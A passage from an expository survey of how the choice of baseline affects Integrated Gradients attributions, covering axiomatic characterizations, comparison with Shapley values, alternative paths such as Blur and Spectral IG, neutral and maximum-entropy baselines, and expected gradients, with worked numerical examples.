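1. $b$ rises from 0 to 1 while $a$ is 0. The output stays at 0.
2. $a$ rises from 0 to 1 while $b$ is 1. The output rises by 1, and $a$ gets the credit.
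3. $b$ falls back to 0 while $a$ is 1. The output falls by 1, and $b$ gets −1.

The attributions are 1 and −1. They add up to the change in output, which is 0, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. On a monotone path, however, $b$ starts and ends at 0, so it stays at 0 throughout. The output then stays at 0 too, and both features get attributions of 0 on every such path, so averaging over these paths can't produce 1 and −1.

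The detour gives $b$ a nonzero attribution even though $b$ has the same value in the input and the baseline. The four axioms therefore do not require zero attribution for the black parts of a killer whale when the baseline is black, although IG assigns it.

To repair the theorem, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual values. The function $ab$ never falls between (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the −1 in the counterexample violates the axiom. They prove that, for smooth functions, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods.

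The proof turns the network into a function that behaves like a cost function. It shifts and flips the features so that the baseline becomes zero and the input becomes positive, then adds a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum. Dummy and completeness fix the attributions of the linear part, so the proof can use linearity to subtract them. A further theorem extends the result to ReLU networks, provided that almost all of the paths spend almost no time on creases. Nobody knows whether the original four axioms, without the new one, imply that a method is an average of paths of some kind.

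The same gap affected a uniqueness claim by Sundararajan and Najmi and another in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020). Adding non-decreasing positivity as an axiom repairs both claims.

### Four sets of axioms that lead to IG

The repaired theorem still allows infinitely many methods, since any mixture of monotone paths will do. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that each of four stronger sets of requirements leaves only IG:

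| Candidates | Requirements | What the distinctive requirement means |
|---|---|---|
| Methods with a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | The path has the same shape for every baseline and input |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to feature values |
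| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | A feature with a steeper slope everywhere gets at least as much attribution per unit of distance |
| All methods that use a baseline | A rule for products of powers, continuity | For $a^2b$ with a zero baseline, $a$ gets 2/3 of the output and $b$ gets 1/3 |

Affine scale invariance, in the first row, closes the loophole that Lerma and Lucas found. It lets one rescale any problem so that every feature has a baseline value of 0 and an input value of 1. Because all features then share both values, symmetry forces the path to be straight, and undoing the rescaling keeps it straight.

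Symmetric monotonicity also explicitly requires that a feature at its baseline value get zero attribution, so anyone who objects to that result for black pixels has a reason to reject the axiom. The theorem in that row covers smooth functions. For ReLU networks, it needs either non-decreasing positivity as well or a version of the axiom that compares small finite steps. The rule in the last row determines IG for functions that a Taylor series can approximate, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend this result to ReLU networks by smoothing the creases.

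How convincing these results are depends on the extra axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality makes more obvious sense for investors sharing a return than for the features of a model. They also doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

### Shapley values can give another ranking from the same baseline

The Shapley value is one of the mixtures that the repaired theorem allows. It switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and averages the change in output from switching each feature over all possible orders.

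In the $\min(a, b)$ example, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. For the Shapley value, the output stays at 0 until both features have switched, so whichever switches second gets 1. Averaging over the two orders gives 1/2 each. Both methods satisfy all seven axioms listed above, as well as non-decreasing positivity, yet IG ranks $a$ first and the Shapley value ties the two features.

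Adding a small term breaks the tie and makes the two methods rank the features in opposite orders. For $f = \min(a, b) + 0.2b$, both methods give $b$ an extra 0.6, by linearity. IG attributes 1 to $a$ and 0.6 to $b$, so $a$ ranks first. The Shapley values are 0.5 for $a$ and 1.1 for $b$, so $b$ ranks first. Fixing the baseline therefore does not determine the ranking, even among methods that satisfy the same basic axioms.

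Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers for $\min(a, b)$ "somewhat subjective". Sundararajan and Najmi trace the disagreement to two axioms, each satisfied by only one of the methods. One is proportionality, which IG satisfies and the Shapley value does not. For $(a + b)^3$ with a zero baseline and the input (5, 1), IG divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

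Unlike IG, the Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that raising a feature not lower its attribution if the output never falls when that feature rises. For $\min(a, b)$ with $b = 3$ and a zero baseline, IG gives $a$ an attribution of 2.9 when $a$ is 2.9, but 0 when $a$ is 3.1, because $b$ is then the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value of $a$ rises from 1.45 to 1.5.

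The two methods are closer than these examples suggest. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine cutting each feature's change into many small steps and computing Shapley values as if each step were a separate feature. When the steps are taken in random order, all the features advance at nearly the same pace. As the number of steps grows, the path approaches the straight line, and each feature's total over its steps approaches its IG attribution if the function is smooth.

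IG also has practical advantages for networks. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so following even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Each order also passes through images in which some pixels are black and the rest have their actual values. Sundararajan and Najmi consider these less realistic than the dimmed photographs that IG uses.

### Every axiom takes the baseline as given

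IG satisfies all of these axioms with any baseline the user supplies, including a black image, a white image, random noise or a photograph of something else. When two baselines rank features differently, both sets of attributions satisfy every axiom, so the axioms give no reason to prefer either. Linearity relates the attributions of different models, and symmetry relates those of different features, but both keep the baseline fixed.

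Affine scale invariance is no exception, because the two baselines it involves are the same baseline in different units. Suppose a model's output is twice the temperature in Celsius, the input is 20 °C and the baseline is 0 °C, so the attribution is 40. In Fahrenheit the input is 68 and the baseline is 32, and the attribution is still 40. A user who leaves the baseline at 0 has switched to 0 °F, about −18 °C, and gets an attribution of about 76. Kindermans and colleagues caused the same kind of change when they shifted the pixel values of digit images but kept a baseline of zeros. The axiom requires users to convert the baseline correctly, but it gives no reason for starting at 0 °C.

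The symmetry axiom does not limit how much two features' attributions can differ when their baseline values differ. For $f = a + b$ and the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature an attribution of 1. The baseline (0, 0.9) gives 1 to $a$ and only 0.1 to $b$, although the two features play identical roles in the function and have the same input value.

The axioms also don't guarantee that similar baselines give similar rankings. Lundstrom and colleagues studied how fast IG's attributions can change as the input changes. Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, the slope with respect to feature $i$ never exceeds $M$ in magnitude, and the feature has a range of width $w$. Then the feature's attribution changes by at most $M + wL/2$ per unit of movement in the input. Swapping the input and the baseline only reverses the signs of the attributions, so the same bound applies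 when the baseline moves.

The bound fails at the creases in ReLU networks, where the gradient jumps. The function $f = |a - b|$, which has a single crease, shows how much the attributions can change. For the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0.01) gives attributions of −1 for $a$ and 0.99 for $b$, while the baseline (0, −0.01) gives 1 and −1.01. Moving one baseline value by 0.02 reverses the signed ranking, even though the output is 0.01 at both baselines. An individual crease in a trained network probably has a much smaller effect.

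Some users average IG over a reference distribution, as in expected gradients, instead of choosing one baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues show that dummy, linearity, implementation invariance and affine scale invariance carry over directly. The other axioms need new versions:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the reference distribution.
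- Sensitivity: if the baselines match the input in every feature but one, and their average output differs from the output at the input, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Symmetry: two interchangeable features with equal values in the input get equal attributions if swapping them leaves the reference distribution unchanged.
- Non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls on the way from any baseline in the distribution to the input, no attribution is negative.

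The new version of symmetry makes a noise baseline less arbitrary. For $f = a + b$ and the input (1, 1), a single noise baseline of (0.2, 0.7) gives attributions of 0.8 and 0.3. Averaging over all noise baselines with values uniform between 0 and 1 gives 0.5 for each feature. The axiom helps less when the baselines are real photographs, because a pixel near the top often shows sky and a pixel in the centre often shows the object, so swapping them would change the distribution. IG satisfies these new axioms for any reference distribution, so the user has to choose the distribution instead of the baseline.

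### Changing the path instead of the baseline

Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs along the line is to change the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves only the features with the smallest gradients at each step, to avoid regions where the gradients are large and erratic. It still satisfies symmetry, because interchangeable features with equal values have equal gradients and so move together.

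But it loses other guarantees. The route depends on the network's gradients, so averaging two models can change the route, and linearity is no longer guaranteed. The size of a gradient also depends on the feature's units, so converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit can change the order in which features move. The user must still supply the baseline where the path starts.

Xu and colleagues claim that their method, Blur IG, removes the need for a baseline. Its path starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. They support this choice with axioms about images, mainly that moving away from the photograph should only destroy structure, never create it. Blurring satisfies this axiom, but blending a photograph with noise can create new light and dark spots that the network may respond to. The Gaussian blur is the only smoothing filter that satisfies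 the axiom and also treats all directions and scales alike.

Unlike the axioms for IG, these axioms bear on where the path should start, since they count against starting from noise. They also address a weakness of the symmetry axiom, which ignores where pixels are in an image. But Blur IG still has a starting image, and its attributions add up to the score of the photograph minus the score of that image. The user has to choose a maximum blur, which Xu and colleagues say should be large enough to leave no information. The method therefore replaces a free choice of image with a choice of blur, rather than removing the baseline.

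Their evidence is mostly example images. In one, the network recognised a carton of eggnog. Blur IG highlighted the label, while IG with a noise baseline highlighted the top of the carton. The network classified similar containers without the label as water jugs, which suggests that the label mattered.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* keeps an ordinary baseline but changes the path from the baseline to the image. It splits the difference between the two into components by singular value decomposition. The path adds the largest components first, which usually hold broad shapes, and the smallest last, which usually hold fine texture and noise.

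The paper states that this path keeps all of IG's axiomatic guarantees, but its symmetry proof covers only rotations and reflections of the whole image. The path can violate the original symmetry axiom even on a 2 × 2 image. Suppose the photograph differs from the baseline by 2 in the top left pixel and by 1 in the other three. After the path adds the larger component but before it adds the smaller one, the top right pixel has moved by 1.17 and the bottom right pixel by 0.72. Both started at the same distance from their final values, so symmetry would require them to move together. The top right pixel also overshoots its final value and then returns, so the path is not monotone and the repaired uniqueness theorem does not cover it. As with the detour above, a pixel whose value equals the baseline can get a nonzero attribution.

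The paper tests three paths with three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the classifier ResNet18. It scores them with DiffID, which is the insertion score minus the deletion score. The insertion score measures the network's confidence as pixels are added in order of attribution, and the deletion score measures it as pixels are removed in the same order. A good ranking should raise confidence early during insertion and lower it early during deletion, so a higher DiffID is better.

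| Path | Zero baseline | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each path does best with a different baseline. Spectral IG's scores differ by at most about 0.03 across baselines, much less than IG's. The paper takes this as a sign that the spectral path is robust to the choice of baseline. Its score is, but baselines with similar scores may still rank features differently.

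The choice of baseline also affects which path scores best. Spectral IG leads IG on DiffID by 0.189 with the zero baseline but by only 0.010 with the blurred one, and Guided IG comes first with the mean-colour baseline. The paper's main comparison uses the zero baseline for all three methods, where Spectral IG has its largest advantage over IG. DiffID is a removal test, so its scores also depend on the value that replaces the removed features, and a different value could change which baseline scores best.

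The advantage does not extend to text. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, Spectral IG at its standard setting scored 0.223 and IG scored 0.272, both with the language model DistilBERT. The components of a matrix of word vectors have no obvious order from coarse to fine, so there is less reason to add the largest first.

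## The case for a single neutral input

The axioms hold for every baseline, so a reason to prefer one has to come from what the baseline means. The oldest proposal is to use a single input that represents "no information", which can mean two things. An absence baseline looks empty to a person, as a black image does. An undecided baseline is an input for which the model favours no class, whatever the input looks like. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on both ideas in 2017, when they wrote that most networks have a natural baseline where the prediction is neutral and chose the black image as that baseline for object recognition. But an input can easily have one of these properties without the other.

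### Inputs that look empty

Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to have a score near zero and to convey "a complete absence of signal", because an unsuitable image can easily meet the first requirement alone. In their example, someone creates an adversarial example by making very slight changes to a photograph of a microscope, calculated to mislead the network, until its score for "elephant" is zero. This image would meet the score requirement as the baseline for a photograph of an elephant. But IG would measure every pixel's difference from a picture of a microscope, and the microscope's outline could appear in the attributions.

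A black image has no outline that could appear in the attributions. It is also a valid input for the network and the same for every photograph, so other people can easily reproduce the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that an image of pure noise contains no objects either. They prefer black because it may give cleaner pictures of edges, but that reason concerns how the attributions look, not how the network works.

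### Empty text

Text has no equivalent of a black image, so Sundararajan and colleagues set every token's embedding, the vector that represents it, to zero. No real text corresponds to this baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so a zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

IG's formula shows why the length matters. With a baseline of zeros, a token's total attribution is the dot product of its embedding $e$ and the average gradient $\bar g$ along the line from baseline to input, so

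$$|e \cdot \bar g| \le \lVert e \rVert \, \lVert \bar g \rVert$$

If the embedding has length 0.1 and the average gradient has length 2, the attribution is between -0.2 and 0.2. The argument therefore depends on whether unimportant words have short embeddings, and Sundararajan and colleagues report no measurements of this. Many current language models rescale each token's vector to a standard length before the first layer uses it, so a short embedding can still have a large effect.

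The zero baseline gave useful results on a model that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The phrase "how many" got credit for predictions of a number, as expected. The name "charles" got credit for a prediction of yes or no, which revealed an undesirable correlation the model had learned. Sundararajan and colleagues did not try other baselines on this model, so the example does not show that zero was the best choice.

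Even a baseline of zeros can require further decisions. For a translation model, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" sets every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. All the attribution therefore goes to the words and none to the markers. Setting the markers to zero as well could have given them some of the attribution.

Another option is to replace each token with one from the model's own vocabulary. Padding tokens fill short texts up to a common length, and mask tokens stand for hidden words. Models usually skip padding, so they may learn little about it in training. Mask tokens suit only models that learned to fill in masked words, such as BERT and Steerling-8B. Four text baselines had similar scores in the 2025 study of sociopsychological markers, so it gives no clear reason to prefer one of them.

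### Blank inputs still produce predictions

A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 for every input, including a blank one. If a baseline gives 1,000 classes equal probability, each gets 0.1%, so the baseline can favor no class and also have a score near zero. With two classes, equal probability means 50% each, and a baseline with a score near zero for one class has a score near 100% for the other.

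Suppose a network gives a black image a 98% probability of being a healthy scan and gives a real scan 99%. With the black baseline, the attributions for the real scan add up to only 0.01. They explain the rise from 98% to 99%, but not why the network assigns the scan such a high probability of being healthy.

The check on the score causes more trouble outside classification. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) study DETR, a network that finds objects in a photograph and outputs class scores and box coordinates for each one. Given a completely black image, DETR still outputs boxes and class scores. Finding an image whose box coordinates are all zero would mean working backwards from an output to an input, which Cui and Fan consider almost impossible in a deep network.

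Cui and Fan propose using a black image as the reference input and the network's output for that image as the reference output. If the network places the left edge of a box at 200 for the black image and at 120 for the photograph, the attributions add up to −80. When they attribute the output to features inside the network, their baseline is the features that the black image produces. They object to methods that set these internal features to zero, because there may be no identifiable image that produces such features.

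Cui and Fan recommend a zero baseline, the black image, because they believe that people and networks both judge an image by its pixel values, and that the implied reference for a pixel value is 0. They compare this to a car's speed, which people measure relative to the road without saying so. This argument for an absence baseline does not require the network to treat the black image as empty. Cui and Fan also allow any other image as the baseline, provided the user reads the attributions as a comparison with that image.

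The comparison with speed is not convincing. Everyone agrees that the road is stationary, but the colour that a pixel value of 0 represents depends on the encoding. People cannot identify a neutral colour by eye either, since a white page looks as empty as a black one.

Their experiments do not test whether black is a better choice than other images. On 1,194 photographs from COCO, they measured the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the output. For class probabilities, the average gap was 0.03 for IG applied to features from DETR's encoder and 0.98 for ODAM, which uses a single gradient. But IG satisfies completeness with any baseline, so a white image or noise could also give a small gap with enough steps.

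Zero can also carry information, as it does for blood sugar. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, point out that when 1 means that something is present and 0 that it is absent, an absence always gets an attribution of zero under a baseline of zeros. If a loan applicant has never missed a payment and this is recorded as 0, the clean history gets no credit, however much it helped. For images, Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, gives the example of a classifier that separates black images from white ones. A black image is a perfect example of one of its classes, even though it contains no objects.

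### What counts as undecided

Tan argues that the usual baselines are uninformative to people, or in relation to the data, but that what matters is whether they are uninformative to the model. This can be measured with the entropy of the model's probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \ln p_c$$

The entropy of a model's prediction is 0 when the model is certain of one class, and highest when all $C$ classes are equally likely. With ten classes, the maximum is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. Tan's maximum-entropy baseline is the input whose prediction has the highest entropy.

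One advantage of this definition is that it does not depend on how the data are encoded. When Kindermans and colleagues shift the pixel values in their digit experiment, the undecided inputs shift too, but the baseline of zeros does not.

However, a tie between the classes is not always the natural reference. Izzo and colleagues use a neutrality value, the output at which the person using the model would change their decision. If a bank rejects applicants whose risk of default is above 20%, the neutrality value is 0.2. The attributions then add up to the difference between an applicant's predicted risk and the bank's threshold, which a rejected applicant would probably want to know about.

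Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, defines the neutral prediction as the best prediction a model could make without knowing anything about the case. For a numerical outcome this is usually the average, and for a classifier it is the frequency of each class. If 1% of people have a disease, the neutral prediction is 1%, not 50%. For a patient with a predicted risk of 1%, the log-odds attributions add up to 0 if the model predicts 1% at the baseline, but to about −4.6 if it predicts 50% there. The second total mostly reflects how rare the disease is.

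For a two-class model with equally common classes and a threshold of 50%, all three definitions pick out the same output. In other cases, the user has to choose among them based on what the explanation is for.

### Finding an undecided input

Tan finds the maximum-entropy baseline by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction raises the entropy. One search is enough for each model, because the result does not depend on the image being explained.

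Tan compared baselines on all 10,000 MNIST test digits with a removal test, which replaces pixels with positive attributions and gives a score that reflects how uncertain the network becomes. With a fully connected network, the average score was 0.321 for the maximum-entropy baseline, 0.272 for zeros, 0.250 for black, 0.188 for white and 0.010 for random attributions. (Zero and black differ because the rescaled pixels ran from −0.42 to 2.82.) But the test also used the maximum-entropy baseline as the replacement value, which probably favoured it. When Tan required every pixel of the maximum-entropy baseline to have the same value, the score was 0.277, just above the score for zeros.

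Izzo and colleagues search in a more restricted way. They begin with a network that has a single neuron, whose output rises or falls steadily with each feature:

1. Choose a number $p$ between 0 and 1, starting at 0.
2. Set every feature with a positive weight to its $p$-quantile, the value that a share $p$ of the data falls below. Set every feature with a negative weight to its $(1-p)$-quantile.
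3. Compute the output. If it is close enough to the neutrality value, stop.
4. Otherwise raise $p$ slightly and repeat.

At $p = 0$ every feature is at the value that lowers the output most, and at $p = 1$ at the value that raises it most. If the output changes continuously in between, it has to pass through the neutrality value, so the search can find a baseline.

For networks with hidden layers, Izzo and colleagues treat each neuron as a small network of its own and work backwards from the output, looking for inputs that give each neuron its required value. This produces a separate baseline for each copy of a neuron in the first hidden layer, rather than a single input, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. The baselines also depend on the network's internal weights, so two networks that compute the same function could have different baselines.

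Izzo and colleagues tested the neutral baseline with Shapley values instead of integrated gradients, on 100 synthetic datasets with five independent features each and on a sample of real credit card default data. They replaced the features ranked most important with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much its performance fell. Averaging over baselines drawn from the training data did best on the synthetic data, while the neutral baseline did best on the credit card data. They conclude that the two approaches rank features equally well.

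Morasso and colleagues search for a point on the decision boundary of a two-class model, where each class has a probability of one half:

1. Start from an example and compute the probability of each class.
2. Pick a random training example from the class that the model currently considers less likely.
3. Move towards it. The fraction of the distance covered is the gap between the model's probability and 0.5, so a probability of 0.9 gives a step of 40% and a probability of 0.6 gives a step of 10%. An optional factor shrinks later steps.
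4. Repeat until the probability is close enough to 0.5.

The user runs the search many times and picks the boundary point closest to the input. Morasso and colleagues show that the steps become zero only on the boundary, but this does not prove that the search always gets there, because it can stall earlier if the steps shrink too fast.

The search was tested on four synthetic datasets. On the two datasets with only two features, including one of interlocking spirals, the points it found lay on the boundary drawn by SplineCAM, an exact method for small networks. SplineCAM can't handle more features, so for the other two datasets, including the simulated brain images, the points were checked against an approximate two-dimensional map. These experiments support the claim that the search can locate the boundary, at least on synthetic data, but they don't establish that a boundary point gives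 a more accurate ranking than another baseline.

### Choosing among undecided inputs

A network usually has many inputs for which all classes are equally likely. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and requiring ten classes to be equally likely imposes only nine independent conditions on them. If any such inputs exist, they typically form a surface with 775 dimensions. Tan gives no rule for choosing among them, so the result can depend on where the gradient ascent starts.

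The choice affects the ranking even in a linear model. Suppose the log-odds that a lender approves a loan are $2a + b - 10$, where $a$ is a score for income and $b$ is a score for savings. Among all applicants, $a$ is spread evenly from 0 to 4 and $b$ from 0 to 12. An applicant with $a = 3$ and $b = 9$ has log-odds of 5. The model is undecided wherever $2a + b = 10$, so every undecided baseline leaves 5 to divide:

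| Rule for choosing the baseline | Baseline $(a, b)$ | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quantiles (Izzo and colleagues) | (2, 6) | 2 | 3 |
| Closest boundary point (Morasso and colleagues) | (1, 8) | 4 | 1 |
| Closest boundary point, with $b$ in units four times as large | (2.5, 5) in the original units | 1 | 4 |

Izzo and colleagues call their baselines fair because each feature is at a comparable point in its own distribution. They prove that such a baseline exists for a single neuron, but they adopt this definition of fairness without deriving it. One advantage of the rule is that quantiles do not depend on units, so changing the units of $b$ leaves the attributions at 2 and 3. Its weakness is that it sets each feature separately. If a model's output rises with height and falls with body weight, then at $p = 0.1$ the baseline is a person who is shorter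 than about 90% of people and also heavier than about 90%, a combination few people have.

Morasso and colleagues argue for their rule because it avoids the repeated boundary crossings that they blame for mixed signs. The line from the closest boundary point to the input can't cross the boundary again, since any second crossing would be closer to the input. The gradient at the closest point is perpendicular to the boundary, so it points along the line towards the input. If the gradients keep the same signs along the line, every feature gets a positive attribution for the predicted class.

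Whether this is an advantage is debatable. For a linear model, using the closest boundary point as the baseline gives each feature a share of the total proportional to the square of its weight. In the lending example, income gets four times as much as savings for every approved applicant, including one with a low income and large savings. The attributions are also positive by construction. If the model also penalised debt, the closest baseline would always have more debt than the approved applicant, so debt would get a positive attribution even if the applicant were heavily indebted. Looking at the distances and average gradients separately, as Morasso and colleagues recommend, would at least show that the model penalises debt.

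The rule also depends on how one measures distance. Morasso and colleagues use Euclidean distance, which changes with the units of the features, and in the example a change of units reverses the ranking. Standardising the features first would remove the dependence on the original units, but it is only one of several reasonable ways to scale them.

### Undecided images full of structure

The 2017 warning about the altered microscope image also applies to baselines for which the network scores its classes about equally. The technique that lowers an image's score for "elephant" to zero can also even out its class scores, and the result may still look like an ordinary photograph.

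In *FRInGe*, for example, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) adjusted a photograph step by step so that the predictions of the image classifier ResNet-18 moved towards a tie between all classes. When the changes did not have to be smooth, the entropy of the predictions changed considerably while the picture stayed close to the original. The attributions along this path were speckled. This is only one image, but the result fits the long-established finding that changes too small for people to notice can alter a network's prediction.

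The problem is especially serious for the rule of Morasso and colleagues. Many adversarial attacks search for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary, and such a change would end at the closest boundary point. With that point as the baseline, the top-ranked pixels would be the ones that most easily mislead the network when changed. This may be worth knowing, but the baseline would still show nearly everything in the photograph.

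Morasso and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the baseline to lie within the data distribution. Their search produces only blends of the starting example and training examples from both classes. Blends of photographs, however, fall outside the data distribution, and Morasso and colleagues did not test the method on photographs.

FRInGe, the method of Martino and Tschiatschek, does not start from a chosen baseline image. The user specifies a reference output, normally equal probabilities for all classes, and the method moves from the photograph towards an image with that output:

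1. Compute the network's probabilities for the photograph.
2. Plot a path from these probabilities to equal ones. The square roots of any set of probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, and the path follows the shortest route across it. With two classes, the path from 100% and 0% to a tie passes through about 85% and 15% at the halfway point.
3. Change the photograph slightly so that its prediction moves towards the next point on the path. Limits on the change in pixels and in probabilities keep the steps small, and a penalty discourages rough patterns.
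4. Repeat for every point on the path, adding up the gradients along the way. Reverse the signs at the end, so that the attributions run from the final image to the photograph.

The final image serves as the baseline and differs for each photograph. Martino and Tschiatschek justify the route through the probabilities with a theorem from statistics, which singles out their way of measuring the distance between probability distributions. No such theorem determines the route through the images, which depends on settings they tuned separately for each network, including the penalty for roughness and the limits on step size. So although the reference output is a principled choice, the image that represents it depends partly on tuning.

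The final image also may not reach a tie, where every class is equally probable. With 1,000 classes and no limit on how far the pixels could move in one step, ResNet-50's final predictions had an average KL divergence of 2.4 from equal probabilities, on a scale from 0 for a tie to 6.9 for complete certainty. Spreading the probability evenly over about 90 classes and giving the rest none would produce the same divergence. Limiting the pixel changes in each step often made completeness more accurate, but tended to leave the predictions even further from a tie.

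The main experiments used 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six networks. One measure gives higher scores when the sizes of the attributions match the gain in the network's confidence as pixels are restored to a blurred image. On this measure, FRInGe scored 0.597 against IG's 0.443 with ResNet-18, and 0.761 against 0.673 with Inception-v3. On the ordinary insertion score, Blur IG beat FRInGe by 0.563 to 0.492 with ResNet-18, perhaps because the test uses blurring. FRInGe also took about 19 times as long as IG with 300 steps on ResNet-18.

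These results do not show that an undecided baseline is better than an absence baseline. FRInGe changes both the baseline and the path, and Martino and Tschiatschek tuned its settings on some of the evaluation photographs. Their comparisons also suggest that smoothing matters a great deal. Without it, FRInGe did worse on both measures for all six networks, although the reference output was the same.

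### Using real inputs near the neutral prediction

Hentschel avoids artificial images by using only observed inputs. The neutral inputs of a nonlinear model usually form a curve or surface, so Hentschel averages IG over the real examples that lie close to it:

1. Compute the neutral prediction and each training example's gap from it.
2. Give each example a weight that falls as its gap grows, at a rate set by a bandwidth. An example whose gap equals the bandwidth gets 61% of the weight of one with no gap, and an example at three times the bandwidth gets about 1%. Hentschel suggests a bandwidth that only 5% of the gaps fall below.
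3. Adjust the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average prediction is exactly neutral.
4. Run IG from each example and average the attributions using these weights.

If the predictions in the data all lie above the neutral prediction, or all lie below it, no weights can satisfy the third step. Hentschel treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the model or the data.

A synthetic example shows why a single neutral input is not enough. The function is $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, and both features have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 2, so the neutral inputs lie on the parabola where $f = 2$. The input (3, 3) has an output of 7. IG attributes 4 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$ when the baseline is (1, 2), but 0 to $x_1$ and 5 to $x_2$ when it is (−1, −2), although both baselines are neutral. The average input, (0, 0), has an output of 1,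 so it isn't neutral.

Hentschel generated a million examples from this function. With the weights, they were equivalent to about 88,000 equally weighted examples. Compared with averaging over all the examples, the new method raised the attribution of $x_1$ by 0.44 and lowered that of $x_2$ by the same amount, for every input. This can reverse the ranking for an input whose two attributions are close. But $x_1$ ranked first with both methods by average absolute attribution, which people often use to rank features across a whole dataset. The averages for $x_1$ and $x_2$ were 1.68 and 0.87 with the new method, and 1.78 and 0.80 with all the examples.

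In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) applies similar reasoning to Shapley values. Hentschel derives the method from the question of why a prediction differs from one made without any information about the case. This question determines the neutral prediction, but several reference distributions give that prediction on average. Hentschel prefers examples whose individual predictions are close to neutral, and uses the data to set how often each kind of neutral input appears.

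When an auditor or regulator needs to see one specific baseline, Hentschel recommends the neutral input closest to the average input. In the synthetic example, this is roughly (−0.37, 0.13), and using it changes each attribution by about 0.3 compared with the weighted average. Like the rule of Morasso and colleagues, this choice depends on the units of the features. Hentschel also warns that the point may lie in a region with little data.

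Hentschel also tested the method on real data. For a nearly linear model of house prices, all reasonable baselines gave broadly similar attributions. For a digit classifier, the weighted neutral examples and other reference distributions gave largely similar attributions on average but different ones for individual predictions. The attributions from a black image were sharply different from both.

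## Averaging over many reference inputs

Black images, zero vectors and undecided inputs all give a missing feature one definite value, but not knowing a patient's blood sugar is different from believing it is zero, or any other number. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) represent a missing feature by the range of values it takes in a dataset. Their method, expected gradients, replaces the single baseline with a reference distribution, usually the training data, and averages IG over it.

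### The formula and how to sample it

For a reference distribution $D$, expected gradients gives feature $i$ the attribution

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random references $x'$ from $D$ and random positions $\alpha$ on the line from the reference to the input. Computing a separate integral for every reference would be slow. Since both steps are averages, one round of sampling can cover them together:

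1. Draw a reference at random from the training data and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at the blend of reference and input that $\alpha$ specifies, and multiply each component by that feature's distance from the reference.
3. Repeat many times and average the results.

Each draw costs one gradient computation. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the equivalent for Shapley values, which they call Random Baseline Shapley.

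Completeness, like the other axioms, has a version for distributions, in which the attributions add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over the references. If a model predicts a risk of 30% for one patient and 12% on average for the patients in the training data, that patient's attributions add up to 18 percentage points.

In a linear model, expected gradients gives the same attributions as IG with the average input as its baseline, because the slopes are constant and only the average difference between the input and the baselines matters. The two methods can differ when the model is nonlinear. Suppose the risk is $x^2$, where $x$ is a standardised measurement that is dangerous when it is too high or too low. For a patient with $x = 0$, the average input is also 0, so IG from the average input gives an attribution of 0. Expected gradients gives −1, because the normal measurement makes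 this patient's risk 0, while the average risk over all patients is 1.

Averaging also makes it less likely that a feature gets zero attribution because it matches the baseline. A black pixel in a photograph of a killer whale, for example, differs from the pixel in the same place in most other photographs. Erion and colleagues show that, on ImageNet photographs, expected gradients can highlight black pixels that IG with a black baseline misses.

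### What each distribution assumes

Choosing a reference distribution means making an assumption about what a missing feature could have been. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* discusses several options for images:

| References | Assumption about a missing pixel | Effect on distances |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | It could have any value, whatever its neighbours look like | Signed distances average zero for a mid-grey pixel |
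| Gaussian noise around the input | It is probably close to its actual value | Signed distances average zero for every pixel |
| Blurred copies of the input | It resembles the average of its neighbours | Pixels in smooth areas barely change |
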